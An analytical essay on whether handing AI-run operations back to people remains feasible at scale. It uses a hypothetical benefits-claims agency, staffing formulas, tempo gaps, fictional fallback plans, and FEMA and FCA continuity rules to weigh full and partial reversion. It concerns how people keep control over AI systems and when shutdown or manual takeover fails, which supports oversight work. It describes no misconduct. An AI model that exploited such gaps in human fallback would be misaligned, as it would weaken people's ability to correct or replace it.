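# Whether Handing Operations Back to People Still Means Anything Once AI Runs Them Beyond Human Scale and Speed

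## What human reversion is and when an operation outgrows it

Human reversion is when people take back work that an automated system was doing. Organisations plan for it in case the system fails or they have to switch it off because they no longer trust it. Much thinking about AI safety relies on the same idea. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on financial firms that depend on AI, Shelby (2026) observes that people routinely cite human oversight as the remedy for AI failure. This remedy assumes that people could do the work.

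Suppose an AI system decides a million claims a day for a public agency that pays health benefits. The managers find that it is approving claims it should refuse, so they turn it off. The emergency plan is to switch to manual processing. What do the staff do next?

This case combines a hypothetical AI with real claim volumes. Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, processed 480.6 million Medicare services in 2024–25, about 1.3 million a day, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). Claimants lodged 99.8% of them digitally, and the average service took 0.71 days from lodgement to processing. The agency's average staffing level was 31,442, and those people also ran pensions, child support, disaster payments and 318 service centres. The agency states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, "We do not use AI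 to process claims." Ordinary automation does handle some basic claims with predictable outcomes, as the agency explains in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*.

A plan to "switch to manual" in such a place leaves out most of what matters unless it specifies how staff should handle claims. They could do at least four things: decide every claim themselves to the old standard, decide the urgent ones and let the rest wait, pay every claim on sight and look for mistakes later, or pay nothing until the system comes back.

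Even the first option is less clear than it sounds. The United States has a separate Medicare, and MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on it, describes how the programme's contractors check a claim in *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). Software looks for missing information, then compares the claim with earlier ones to catch duplicates. It also screens claims from practitioners and outpatient departments, and claims for equipment, against more than 4.5 million rules about which items may appear together or in what quantity. One kind of rule would catch a bill for trimming 13 toenails. People review some of the suspected duplicates. Nobody could apply 4.5 million rules from memory, so a clerk without the software would have to use a much cruder set or skip the step.

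### Taking work back, and merely stopping

Full reversion means that people do all of the work again. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, lets a team delegate a task only if the team can reassign it to a human "without friction or stigma". That definition works well for one team and one task, but at a million claims a day the friction comes mostly from the number of people the work would need.

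In partial reversion, people take back some of the work and delay, simplify or drop the rest. The second and third options at the claims agency are both partial reversions. An agency can also split the work by function. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) says AI-enabled infrastructure may need to switch between modes of operation or run several at once. An agency might therefore decide hospital claims by hand while bills for routine visits wait in a queue.

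Neither kind of reversion undoes what the system has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) separates three powers a user might have over an AI agent: to limit what it will do, to stop it while it acts, and to reverse the action afterwards. If the claims system overpaid 200,000 people before anyone noticed, giving the next claim to a clerk does not recover the money. Recovery depends on whether the designers kept the records needed to reverse the payments.

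Shutdown capability is the ability to stop an automated system and leave things in a safe condition, while operational capability is the ability to keep delivering the service without it. People often confuse the two, perhaps because they expect a single button to provide both. The claims agency has excellent shutdown capability. Once the system is off, it makes no more bad payments, and an undecided claim does little damage on its first day. This is a safe state, meaning that the stopped system does no further harm, but it lasts only until clinics need the money for wages. An airliner, by contrast, has no safe state until it lands.

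Legal scholars have noticed the gap between the two powers. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law on halting AI agents, reviews a catalogue by Crootof, Kaminski and Price of the jobs a human in the loop might do, which lists halting the machine and resilience separately. It also reviews Kolt's warning that shutdown may prove "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains more fully how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

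Shelby sorts such cases by what would replace the AI. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the service could fall back to a reduced path, such as a manual process or fixed rules, without exceeding the disruption the firm has decided it can tolerate. It is irreducible if no viable fallback exists. A chatbot backed by a contact centre with enough staff to absorb its queries is degradable. A machine-learning model that screens payments becomes irreducible once the bank has scrapped the old rules engine and kept no other fallback.

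### How many people

Whether a manual process can carry the load is a question with a formula:

N = V × m / H

N is the number of people needed, V is the number of cases a day, m is the human hours each case takes, and H is the productive hours each person supplies per day. The method is old. *Computation of Security Force Requirements*, a page from an undated US Army training text, starts from the hours a guard force must cover in a year and the hours each person can work. It adds that "seldom will any post have enough manpower." The US Air Force has long used an elaborate process of the same general kind, which *Air Force Manpower Determinants* (Robbert, Harrington and colleagues, 2020) examines.

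H is easy to get wrong. Another page of the Army text, *Civil Service Employees*, allows 1,736 productive hours a year for a civilian employee, out of a nominal 2,080. If V is averaged over all 365 days, as the Australian figure is, H must be too, and 1,736 hours over 365 days is about 4.8 hours a day. A planner who sets H to eight hours will hire about 40% too few people.

The staffing ratio compares the people needed with the people there are:

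R = N / S

Here S is the number of trained staff available. When R is above 1, the operation has a scale gap, and the staff can do only 1/R of the work. The table applies this to a million claims a day, with two values of S. The first is unrealistically generous. It assumes that all 31,442 people at an agency the size of Services Australia know how to decide a claim and have no other work. The second assumes 5,000 trained people, a figure chosen only for illustration.

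| Human time per claim | People needed (N) | R with 31,442 staff | Share they can decide | R with 5,000 staff | Share they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17,500 | 0.56 | all | 3.5 | 29% |
| 15 minutes | 52,600 | 1.7 | 60% | 10.5 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 210,000 | 6.7 | 15% | 42 | 2% |

Almost everything turns on m, and m is the number that agencies are least likely to know once software has done the job for years. One rough check comes from Government News' *Services Australia says outstanding claims reduced by 66 per cent*. The agency had taken on 3,000 extra permanent staff late in one year, and by the following July they had processed 1.4 million claims and answered 1.9 million calls. If they worked about eight months at the Army's rate, that is an hour or so for each claim or call, or two and a half hours per claim if the calls took no time at all. Many of those were presumably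 welfare claims, which need more work than a doctor's bill. So five minutes may be fair for the simplest Medicare item, and an hour is not a silly figure for a claim that calls for judgement. (The same sum applies to the AI agents that firms have put to work in 2026, where it is harder to settle what counts as a case.)

The share 1/R also weights all cases equally. If a small part of the caseload accounts for most of the money or hardship, staff who choose cases well can cover far more than 1/R of what matters.

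### How fast

A scale gap is a shortage of people, and adding more would close it. Some work has a different problem, takeover latency, which is the time between a call for a person to take control and that person acting competently. In that time, the person has to notice the call, work out what the system was doing and is about to do, choose a response and carry it out. Working out what the system is doing restores situation awareness, a person's current grasp of the system. Takeover experiments have measured how long people need for such handovers.

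The test for speed compares this latency with the time before harm occurs. If the latency is longer, adding staff does not help, because each new operator needs just as long to understand the screen. Practice, better displays or keeping someone on watch can shorten the latency, but only to a point. Work that needs a response sooner than any person can give one has a tempo gap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in more general terms, between people losing control through too little capacity and losing it through too little reaction time or reach.

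Stopping the system can change the result, because a safe state lengthens the time before harm. The relevant time is the time between the stop and the harm.

### Sorting operations by the two tests

Processing benefit claims is too large a job for the staff, but not too fast for them. The US Medicare contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly three million a day. MedPAC reports that the law gives them 30 days to pay a "clean" claim, one that needs no further investigation, before they owe interest. If the imaginary agency had the same deadline, with 15 minutes a claim and every employee deciding claims, its backlog would grow by about 400,000 a day. If staff take claims in order of arrival, the wait on day t is t × (1 − 1/R), so the first late payment falls around day 75. With only 5,000 trained people, it falls around day 33. However bad the shortage,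 no payment can be late before day 30, so the agency has at least a month to repair the system, hire, or decide which checks to drop.

Missile defence is too fast for people to take over, but not too large. A battery may go weeks without an engagement, and a modest crew can staff it. But a short-range rocket can land less than a minute after launch, and a crew starting from nothing may not be able to work out what is in the air in that time. Doubling the crew would not give it more time. Switching the system off would not help either, because the harm comes from the rocket.

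Electronic trading is too large and too fast for people to take over. Trading firms' software sends and cancels more orders than any trading floor could handle, and it reprices them in less time than a person takes to blink. The failure itself is also dangerous. Shelby notes that when an AI component has autonomy, its errors spread at machine speed before a human can intervene. An exchange can halt the market, which gives people time to think but not the capacity to trade at the old volume.

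Plenty of work passes both tests, including some in agencies whose operations as a whole look impossible to hand back to people. An advisory unit at Services Australia, made up of nine medical advisers and six other health professionals, gives opinions on complex disability pension claims. It completed 1,369 referrals in 2024–25, fewer than two per person per week. If an AI took over that work and then failed, the same fifteen people could resume it, provided they still worked there.

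An operation can also move from one class to another without any change to the automated system. In 2022–23, the average Medicare service in Australia took 1.63 days to process, more than twice as long as in 2024–25. If clinics come to rely on payment within a day, a delay that was once harmless starts to cause some harm.

### Six views of what reversion is worth

People hold six main positions on what the promise to hand an operation back still means once the operation has a scale gap or a tempo gap. Much of their disagreement is factual: how many people manual operation would take, whether anyone could recruit and train them, whether they could take over in time, and how real handovers have gone.

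- Manual fallback becomes fictional, because the trained staff leave and the skills fade while the plan stays on file.
- People need only keep a smaller core running, made up of the essential functions that an organisation has decided in advance it must keep doing in an emergency.
- Being able to stop the system safely is enough, whether or not anyone can carry on the service by hand.
- The fallback for a complex automated system should be a simpler automated system, such as a fixed set of rules, with people in charge of it.
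- People keep control by setting the goals and seeing that they are met, which is close to how Chin and colleagues define control, and they need not be able to do the work themselves.
- Dependence that people cannot undo is itself a loss of control, even if every system works as intended and the right to withdraw survives on paper.

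## The view that manual fallback becomes fictional

An emergency plan that tells a named team to "switch to manual processing" can stay on file for years after the team stops being able to do it. People who hold this view expect most fallbacks to end up this way once AI has run an operation for long enough at a scale or speed that people cannot match. They give four reasons: there would be too few people, there would be too little time, the organisation would already have scrapped the tools and procedures, and nobody left would know the work.

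### How a fallback disappears

The shortage of people is the easiest to show. With 5,000 trained staff and 15 minutes a claim, the imaginary claims agency could decide about a tenth of its claims by hand. Executives at large automated services describe a similar shortage. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference in June 2026 that "we will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops", as Oreskovic reported in *How to run a company* (2026). The security chief of Indeed, a jobs site with 645 million job seekers, made much the same point. Both were talking about people checking the AI's work as it happens, not taking the work back. But checking a decision usually takes less time than making it, so a company without enough people to check the AI's decisions would hardly have enough to make them by hand.

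Where the work has a tempo gap, as in missile defence, no number of people would be enough. Shelby points to a further delay before any handover begins. In "silent degradation", a model keeps returning answers on time and in the right format while the answers get worse. Suppose a lender starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application promptly and the availability monitors show no fault, but the scores no longer fit the applicants. Nobody hands the work to people because nobody has noticed the problem. In Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* (2026), an adviser who had always recommended a human in the loop and a kill switch withdraws that advice. The adviser now thinks the most advanced agents work too fast, too opaquely and on too much data for a person to understand them and then act.

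People also need equipment and usable instructions to take over. A telephone company that has scrapped its switchboards cannot connect calls by hand, however many operators it hires. Written procedures decay less visibly. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists common faults in its guidance on AI agents: staff write emergency instructions once and never test them, or store them on a system that goes down along with the agents. It also lists manual processes that depend on knowledge only one or two people have.

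The people who knew the work eventually leave. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, points out that managers who expect the old abilities to return once they remove the system may find that they are short of skilled staff and have lost whatever the departed staff never wrote down. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, imagines a petrochemical plant whose emergency shutdown equipment works and whose override procedures are in order, but whose staff have practised manual operation so rarely that they could not run the plant safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI.

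Managers can foresee the loss of manual skill and still choose to allow it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much practice to give its human reviewers. A better checker makes human skill less valuable on ordinary days, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's illustration, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, but it gives reviewers no routine practice and catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, it catches 86.8% while the checker is working and 75% when it first fails. The managers accept the loss of skill because the better checker still saves them money on average.

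Promising to retrain people after the failure does not solve this problem. If new training takes four periods to have any effect and the team loses 10% of its capability each period, Gan and Gan calculate that the team must start with 37% more capability than it needs. All these figures are based on assumed values, and the model covers only checking work, which is one part of running an operation.

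### When a fallback counts

Shelby gives firms a way to check whether their manual fallback has become fictional. A firm lists the AI components that each important service depends on, then sorts them by how critical they are and by whether they are substitutable, degradable or irreducible. Critical services with irreducible dependencies go into the top tier, which Shelby calls "the danger zone".

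The weak point in any such scheme is the degradable class, where the service can fall back to a reduced path, because a firm could put almost anything there by writing a manual procedure. Shelby rules this out: "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." Human oversight counts only if the firm staffs the manual path, those people can still work without the AI, and they practice often enough to keep the path usable. Where the firm has scrapped the manual process or let it decay, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and treats the dependency as irreducible, however the firm has registered it.

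Shelby's customer-service chatbot stays degradable only while the contact centre behind it can handle the whole volume of queries, and the firm may be tempted to cut the centre. Suppose 400 people once answered 20,000 queries a day, and the firm lets staff leave until 60 remain. If the chatbot fails, those 60 can answer only 3,000 a day. The firm has lost most of its fallback without changing the chatbot and without any manager deciding to abolish the fallback.

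With Shelby's payment-monitoring model, the fallback disappears on the day the firm retires its old rules engine, a decision somebody could have refused. A review of the new model's accuracy would not reveal that decision, because the model may be excellent. Shelby suggests the firm consider maintaining a set of rules in reserve.

These examples are invented and sorted by judgement, so they cannot be used to estimate how many real fallbacks are fictional. Shelby leaves a numerical score for later work. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator that reads firms' own assessments of whether their services could survive a disruption. Shortly before its rules took full effect in March 2025, the FCA's *Operational resilience* reported limited evidence that firms had tested their response plans, the stopgap actions that buy time while engineers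 restore a system. Firms relied mainly on plans to restore the system and had done much less to show that they could manage without it.

A year later the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress, but the investments it listed were back-ups, standby data centres and new processing centres. According to Decision Focus' *One year in*, a vendor's summary of the findings, firms tended to document their IT systems and give too little weight to people and processes. The FCA was looking at all kinds of disruption, most of it unrelated to AI, and a plan that nobody has tested may still work. Its findings therefore better support calling manual fallback unproven than calling it fictional.

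### Whether an empty plan does harm

The critics also argue that an empty fallback plan is worse than no plan, because managers and officials use it to justify automation that they would otherwise have to refuse.

The idea is older than current AI systems. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied what he called "fantasy documents". These are plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle, and organisations use them to persuade the public that a dangerous system is safe. The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that covered transport and who would replace whom if people died, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) explains how planners came to believe in such plans. Electrical utilities took plans that had worked for natural disasters and applied them to nuclear accidents. A claims agency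 could make the same mistake if it took one afternoon of processing claims on paper as proof that it could do so for a month.

Clarke is less clear about the damage fantasy documents do. Guillén finds him wavering between saying that they change nothing and saying that they make organisations less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second claim is right but thinks the book needed better support for it.

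*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and compares them with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies call for. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms look legitimate, and let agencies shift blame onto junior staff. He studied people who review single decisions, so his argument applies to manual fallback only by analogy. The analogy is fair because an official told that "a human can step in" will rarely ask whether that means correcting one decision or making a million of them by hand.

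Developers can benefit from being vague about human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act treats human oversight, including the power to intervene and override, as a primary safeguard. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, developers have a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying more.

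Even a procedure designed to protect human roles can fail to warn that manual fallback is being lost. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure from the AI lab of the bank Santander. It raises a warning when automated steps take up 80% or more of the time in a process, because manual fallbacks weaken as automated steps accumulate. But a single step with legally required human involvement turns the warning off. In the paper's loan example, software does four of the five steps, and in the fifth, underwriting, the AI does the work while a person supervises. The process reaches the 80% threshold exactly and nobody does any step by hand, yet the procedure gives no warning. The paper's reason is that the legal requirement preserves "a defensible recovery point". The requirement may preserve somebody who can explain a refused loan, but it doesn't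 preserve a staff who can process loans.

The harm an empty fallback plan does depends on what would have happened without it. If the firm would have automated anyway to save money, the plan changes little. If a board or regulator would otherwise have refused, the plan helped cause the automation. Neither Clarke nor Green measures how often that happens, so the charge remains plausible but unproven.

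### What money can restore

Of the four reasons, only lack of time can make reversion strictly impossible, and only for work that has a tempo gap. By contrast, a firm can pay for monitoring that catches silent degradation, for instance by regularly testing the model on cases with known answers.

When there are too few people to take back all the work, they can still take back some of it. The agency's 5,000 trained staff could still decide about 95,000 claims a day, and whether that is enough depends on which claims are essential. The shortage may also be smaller than it looks, because some of the traffic Maybury described consists of AI agents dealing with other agents, and much of it would stop when the agents stopped.

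But for full cover, the agency would need 47,600 more people. At an assumed A$100,000 each, they would cost about A$4.8 billion a year and spend most of their time waiting. That would probably cancel out whatever the agency saved by automating. The view is strongest here, because an organisation could often afford a complete manual fallback only by giving up the benefits it automated to get.

Smaller fallbacks exist, and companies pay for them. Meta has tested human contractors who finish phone calls that its AI agent Muse cannot complete, as Shivam describes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (2026). A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time. The contractors take only some of the calls, so if Muse failed for every user at once, Meta would also have a scale gap, with more calls than the contractors could handle.

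The timing of spending on tools and staff matters most, because a firm can keep its old rules in working order for years but cannot rebuild them on the morning the model fails. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues rate manual fallbacks as recoverable at high cost and the loss of unwritten knowledge as "effectively irreversible", though these ratings are the opinions of experts at one bank's lab. Gan and Gan are more hopeful. In their illustration, the organisation starts to rebuild as soon as the checker fails, and the gap between 21.5% and 75% shrinks to six points within ten periods.

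Estimates of how much work people must do without AI to stay ready vary enormously. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which people keep most of their ability if they do 20% of tasks without AI. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) calculates that radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases themselves to hold their skill constant, and software developers 75%. The share rises as the AI improves, because in Bauer's model people learn only from its failures. A hospital that met the 92% target would automate very little of its radiology. Bauer, who declares an interest as head of a compliance consultancy, sets a stricter target than keeping "most" of an ability, but much of the difference must come from the models' assumptions. Gan and Gan estimate the cost of a more modest aim, which is keeping people able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker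 fails. This adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

Nuclear power shows that a regulator can require operators to stay in practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, roughly a ninth of full-time hours. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. The rule covers small crews whose job still exists, so it doesn't show the cost of keeping thousands of people ready for a job that no longer does.

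A firm can fund a fallback team that turns out to be unable to do the work, so funding alone would not show that the fallback is real. The FCA expects firms to fund their repairs fully and then prove them with repeated tests. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit to deploy, treats the success rate of human reviewers as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. The claims agency could measure it by switching the system off for a sample of claims, giving them to the staff named in the plan, and counting how many they decide correctly in a week. If the result scales up to 95,000 a day, the plan should give that figure.

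## The view that people need only keep a smaller core running

People who favour partial reversion argue that much of what an automated system does in a day can wait, and that staff need only keep up with the part that cannot. A claims agency whose staff can decide 95,000 of a million daily claims could not fully replace its system, but 95,000 might be enough if the agency chooses well which claims cannot wait.

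Emergency planners already think this way. A government department decides in advance which tasks it must keep doing if it loses its headquarters and which it can let stop. An organisation could use the same method to decide which work its people should take back from an AI.

### How planners choose the core

US federal agencies follow continuity directives from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), which replaced a 2017 directive, sets out how to choose the core. An agency first lists its main functions, with the law that requires each one and the product or service that results. It then picks out its mission essential functions, which serve its basic purpose and cannot be put off beyond their "maximum tolerable downtime", the longest disruption the mission can stand without unacceptable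 damage. Work that can wait until the emergency ends is nonessential.

Which operations belong in the core depends on how long the emergency lasts. An agency can put off a routine payment during an emergency that lasts a week, but probably not during one that lasts all winter.

Once the agency's leaders have approved the list, the people responsible for each function write down what it needs, including how many staff, with what skills, and how soon. FEMA's sample entry lists four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance and experience inspecting roads and bridges, who must be at the alternate site within eight hours. A plan that only specifies "switch to manual processing" would omit most of these details. The agency must also state whether it could reduce or alter the function's output in an emergency without the mission failing. This part of the plan covers partial reversion.

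The agency then scores the threats to each function. In FEMA's simplified formula, risk is likelihood times vulnerability times impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The failure of an AI model scores 25 if it is very rare (1), the agency has no protection against it (5), and it would almost certainly stop the function (5). A problem that occurs constantly (5) and that the agency has no protection against (5), but that almost never stops the function (1), also scores 25. FEMA encourages agencies to adapt the formula, and an agency that depends on a very reliable model has good reason to do so.

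To reduce the risks, an agency can spread a function over several sites, move its usual staff to another site, or strengthen the staff, equipment, data and buildings it already uses. It can also devolve some or all of its functions, which means passing authority and responsibility for them to other staff elsewhere. Whatever it chooses, it must be performing all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating the plan and be able to continue for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume.

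A companion directive, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), divides continuity work into four phases: getting ready, activating the plan, operating under it, and establishing a new normal. It requires agencies to write down what will trigger the plan and to plan for disruptions longer than 30 days. The return to normal is called reconstitution, which FEMA's *Continuity Resources* describes as "surviving and/or replacement" personnel resuming normal operations from the original building or a new one.

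The word "surviving" suggests that the planners had in mind disasters that harm staff and buildings. When an AI model fails, the staff and buildings are fine, but every office that uses the model loses it at once. Spreading the work over ten offices does not help if all ten run the same model. Devolution is the closest of FEMA's options to human reversion, because it hands a function to people who normally do something else. FEMA requires those people to have the knowledge, permissions and equipment for the work, and to train and practise for it. An agency that plans to hand claims back to clerks would have to meet the same conditions.

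The directives may change. In March 2025, the White House's executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) called for a review of all national continuity policies within 180 days. It described the functions the government plans around as "overlapping and overbroad." It named the eight national functions and the agency functions that must run without interruption to support them, which are the two tiers above mission essential functions. FEMA's list of resources still includes the 2024 directives. Even if the government rewrites the tiers, an agency will still need to know what it can postpone and for how long.

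Keeping people ready to run a core is also much harder than choosing one. FEMA's continuity office was short of staff in February 2026, during a partial shutdown of its parent department. El Nuevo Día's *“Significativamente limitada” la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional* (2026) reports, citing an email obtained by The Washington Post, that the office had suspended employees and postponed exercises and training. According to the email, the shortage made it harder for the government to keep its essential functions going. The department replied that it was still authorising the training trips that national security required.

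### How long each service can wait

British financial regulators use a method similar to FEMA's, but the FCA starts with who would be harmed rather than what the agency's mission requires. A claims agency might consider catching fraud central to its mission and one patient's refund a detail, but a patient who needs that refund to pay the rent would put it first.

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, introduced the policy together. A firm first identifies its "important business services" by considering how vulnerable its clients are, how soon they need the service, and whether they could get it elsewhere. It then sets an impact tolerance for each service. The FCA (2021) defines this as the level of disruption, measured in time and by any other relevant metric, beyond which further disruption could cause intolerable harm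 to clients or put the financial system at risk. Firms must be able to stay within that limit in a "severe but plausible" disruption.

Several of the detailed rules would improve a plan for partial reversion. A firm must treat each distinct service separately, so an agency under these rules could not register "claims processing" as one service with one limit. It might allow one day for urgent payments and 30 days for routine bills. The agency should set these limits for peak demand, because systems also fail on busy days. It should also consider how several services could fail together because they depend on the same staff or equipment.

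The FCA says resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of keeping the service down until the firm can restore it fully. For example, clerks who rush through claims for a week with half the usual checks could do more damage than a week's delay would.

### A month without the system

Suppose the claims agency has 2,000 trained staff and a claim takes six minutes to decide by hand. A million claims a day would need 100,000 staff hours. If each person works six productive hours a day, the staff can supply 12,000 hours, or 12% of what is needed. The agency would need about 16,700 people to decide every claim by hand.

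Suppose that 60,000 of the daily claims are urgent payments, for people who will go without food or treatment if the money is late. Another 50,000 are safety holds, which somebody must examine before the agency pays because they may point to a dangerous prescription or a stolen identity. Together these 110,000 cases take 11,000 hours. The best argument for partial reversion is that the staffing ratio is 8.3 for the whole operation but only 0.92 for the core, so the scale gap disappears without any hiring or faster work.

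The margin is thin, though. If urgent work and safety holds rise 10% above average, they take 12,100 hours a day and the staff fall behind. The same happens if each of these cases takes 33 seconds longer than the average claim, which seems likely, since urgent and suspicious cases are rarely easy. The figure of six productive hours also applies only to working days. With two days off in seven, each person averages about 4.3 hours a day, even before leave or training, so 2,000 people supply only about 8,600 hours a day. They could cover the core for a month if they all worked every day. If they took their days off, the agency would need at least 570 more people.

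Defenders of this view can accept all of that, because 570 people is a small problem compared with the roughly 21,000 the agency would have to add, at the same weekly hours, to decide everything. An agency that kept 4,000 trained staff would have a comfortable margin with less than a quarter of the people it would need to decide everything.

The other 890,000 claims a day wait. After 30 days there are 26.7 million of them. If the restored system can decide 500,000 more claims a day than arrive, it clears the backlog in about 53 days. In general:

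days to clear = days of outage × claims deferred per day / spare daily capacity

With these numbers, each day of outage takes nearly two days to make up. A system that could only keep pace with new claims would never clear the backlog, so a plan for partial reversion depends partly on how much spare capacity the system has once it is running again.

Who waits longest depends on the order in which the agency processes claims. If it takes the oldest claims first, nobody waits much more than 30 days, but a routine claim that arrives on the day of the repair still waits about 19 days behind the others. If it takes new claims first and uses only spare capacity for old ones, a claim from the last day of the outage can wait 53 days. Doubling the length of the outage doubles the backlog but quadruples the total number of days claimants spend waiting.

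A serious objection is that the core stays small only during a short outage, because deferred work eventually becomes urgent. A clinic can manage for two weeks without its routine payments and then fail to pay its nurses. If the agency's routine claims have a 30-day limit, as clean US Medicare claims do, the first day's 890,000 deferred claims fall due on day 31, and another 890,000 follow the next day. The work that cannot wait then rises from 110,000 cases a day to a million.

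On FEMA's form for an essential function, an agency enters a maximum downtime and a short explanation of the harm from delay. The form has no line for how much deferred work would pile up. An agency could fill it in correctly for every function and still not know that its plan would lead to a backlog of 26.7 million claims.

A backlog also creates work. If 1% of the people with waiting claims phoned each day and each call took six minutes, calls would take nearly 1,800 hours a day by the second day, more than the 1,000 hours the staff have to spare. By day 30 they would take 26,700 hours a day, over twice what the whole staff can supply. The 1% is a guess, but Services Australia's extra staff handled more calls than claims. The agency could stop answering calls, but it would need them to learn when a routine claim had become urgent.

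### Paying last month's amount again

The agency could shrink the backlog by using a cruder rule for the claims that wait. Many claims come from the same clinics and patients every month. A simple program could pay each of them what they received last month, and the agency could settle the difference later.

Suppose the rule covers 700,000 of the 890,000 deferred claims a day. The remaining 190,000 come from people who have no earlier payment to copy or whose circumstances have changed too much. The table shows how many claims would still be unpaid when the system returned, and how long it would take to clear them with spare capacity of 500,000 a day.

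| Length of outage | Unpaid claims without the rule | Days to clear | Unpaid claims with the rule | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.7 million | 5 | 0.6 million | 1 |
| 30 days | 26.7 million | 53 | 5.7 million | 11 |
| 60 days | 53.4 million | 107 | 11.4 million | 23 |

The rule would also help the core. If it covered half of the urgent payments, it would free 3,000 staff hours a day, enough to decide 30,000 other claims.

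After a 30-day outage, the agency still has to check the 21 million payments it made by copying. If the restored system checks every one of them after clearing the unpaid claims, the whole job still takes 53 days. For most of that time, though, the clinics have their money, and the delay is a problem for the agency's accountants. Checking only a sample would take less time but miss some errors.

If 3% of the copied payments were wrong, there would be 630,000 to correct. Some people would be owed money, and others, often those who can least afford it, would have to return money they had already spent. New claimants would fare worst under the rule, because somebody who fell ill this month has no earlier payment to copy.

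Copying last month's payments could even repeat the fault that caused the outage. If the AI had been wrongly approving claims for six weeks before the managers turned it off, last month's payments would include its mistakes. The agency would have to know when the mistakes began and copy the payments from a month before then.

Still, the rule helps claimants more than any plausible amount of hiring would. By the arithmetic above, handling 700,000 claims a day at six minutes each would take another 11,700 people. The copying program is also simple automation, so people take back less work under this plan than the phrase "manual fallback" suggests.

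### When the core is the most automated part

Organisations tend to automate first where delay does the most harm. Their people may therefore have gone longest without doing the most essential tasks.

People can take over the safety holds, for example, only if somebody knows which 50,000 claims to hold, and the AI normally picks them out. Finding them by reading all million claims for 30 seconds each would take the staff about 8,300 hours, more than two-thirds of their combined working day. The agency can avoid this by keeping a way to sort claims without the AI, such as a hardship box on the claim form or a fixed list of dangerous drug combinations. Such crude signs will miss cases, but an agency without any will have no core to run, because its staff will not know where to start.

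Some essential work also leaves people little time to take over. FEMA says its essential functions range from those that allow no downtime to those that can stop for much longer. A twelve-hour startup is too slow for the first kind, and people who need several minutes to understand the screen may be too slow as well. FEMA's remaining options for such work are mainly to spread it over several sites in advance or to strengthen the equipment, both of which keep the machines running. Partial reversion therefore works best for essential tasks that are slow.

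In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls a company's core the "minimum viable company", meaning the assets and services that must come back for operations to continue. He thinks companies now have to count their AI as part of it, including the models, the data they draw on, and their prompts and settings. AI agents also need the accounts and access keys that let them into other systems.

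A company that puts an AI model on that list concedes that it cannot run even its core without the model, unless it also names a substitute. Johnny Yu, of the research firm IDC, thinks most companies have not reached that point, because AI still usually speeds applications up and is not a core part of how they work. If he is right, a typical company that lost its AI would be slow for a while but would otherwise manage. He adds that companies planning to rely deeply on AI have few ways to guarantee service, and he suggests they prepare to switch between models. They may need several, because outages can overlap, as they did in early September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had disruptions that lasted two to three hours.

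A core is also hard to separate from the work it depends on. To make an urgent payment, the claims agency has to confirm who the claimant is, look up a bank account and send a file to a bank. If another department runs the identity checks and has marked them as nonessential, the urgent payments stop on the first morning. FEMA tries to prevent this by requiring agencies to list the internal support and outside partners that each essential function depends on, and to inform those partners. The FCA requires firms to document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service.

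This mapping usually makes the core larger. The agency began with two kinds of claim and now has to keep identity checks, banking, records and a telephone line going too. If each addition needs only 5% of the staff, the four take 2,400 hours a day, and the 2,000 people can no longer get through the urgent claims. The planners can cut the core again, but each cut leaves out somebody who needed the service. Defenders of partial reversion are right that an organisation can do without most of its output for a time, but their assumption that the core will be small is less well supported.

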